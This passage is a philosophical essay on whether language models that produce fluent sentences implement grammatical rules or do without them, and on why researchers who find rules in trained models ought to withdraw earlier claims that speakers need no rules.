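A researcher who switches from the eliminative to the implementational reading of a language model can keep the argument against the stronger claim about innateness, but the indirect argument against rules in people loses its premise. Unless some other system produces equally good sentences without rules, the probability we had raised to 0.6 goes back to 0.1, and our confidence that speakers have rules returns from 60 percent to 90 percent.

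The researcher can also no longer claim that the model rivals symbolic theories, at least for the part of language that the rules cover. Futrell and Mahowald mention people who dismiss linguistic theory because it was useless, or worse, for building the only machines that use language as people do. On the implementational reading, those machines contain a grammar even though their engineers ignored it, so linguistic theory would help explain how they work, even if it may not have helped anyone build them.

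These losses are easy to overlook, because "without rules" can mean that nobody built rules into the network or that the trained network has none. Millière quotes Pablo Contreras Kallens and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that models can learn to produce grammatical language "without language-specific computations or representations". This could well be true of a model before training, but it is false of the trained model if that model has a circuit for subject-verb agreement. The fact that nobody built rules into a network therefore doesn't show that the network has none after training.

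Suppose a researcher argues in 2022 that speakers may not need an agreement rule, because a certain language model manages without one. In 2026 the same researcher reports finding an agreement rule in that model, but does not mention the earlier argument. Even if the report is true and the experiments are excellent, readers who accepted the earlier conclusion still accept it, unaware that it has lost its support. The earlier argument fails if the model has the rule, so stronger evidence for the rule makes it more important to withdraw the old claim.

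People who don't say whether a model eliminates linguistic rules or implements them can also use the same success to support both views. They can cite the model's fluency as proof that grammar is unnecessary when arguing with a linguist, then as proof that the model has learned grammar when writing a paper about it. The model's fluency isn't evidence for either conclusion if it can be used to support both.

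The researcher could correct the earlier paper in a few sentences, stating that the model does have an agreement rule and which meaning of "has a rule" the experiments support. The model would then no longer be a reason to think that speakers can do without such a rule, but it would still be a reason to think that a learner can acquire one from text.
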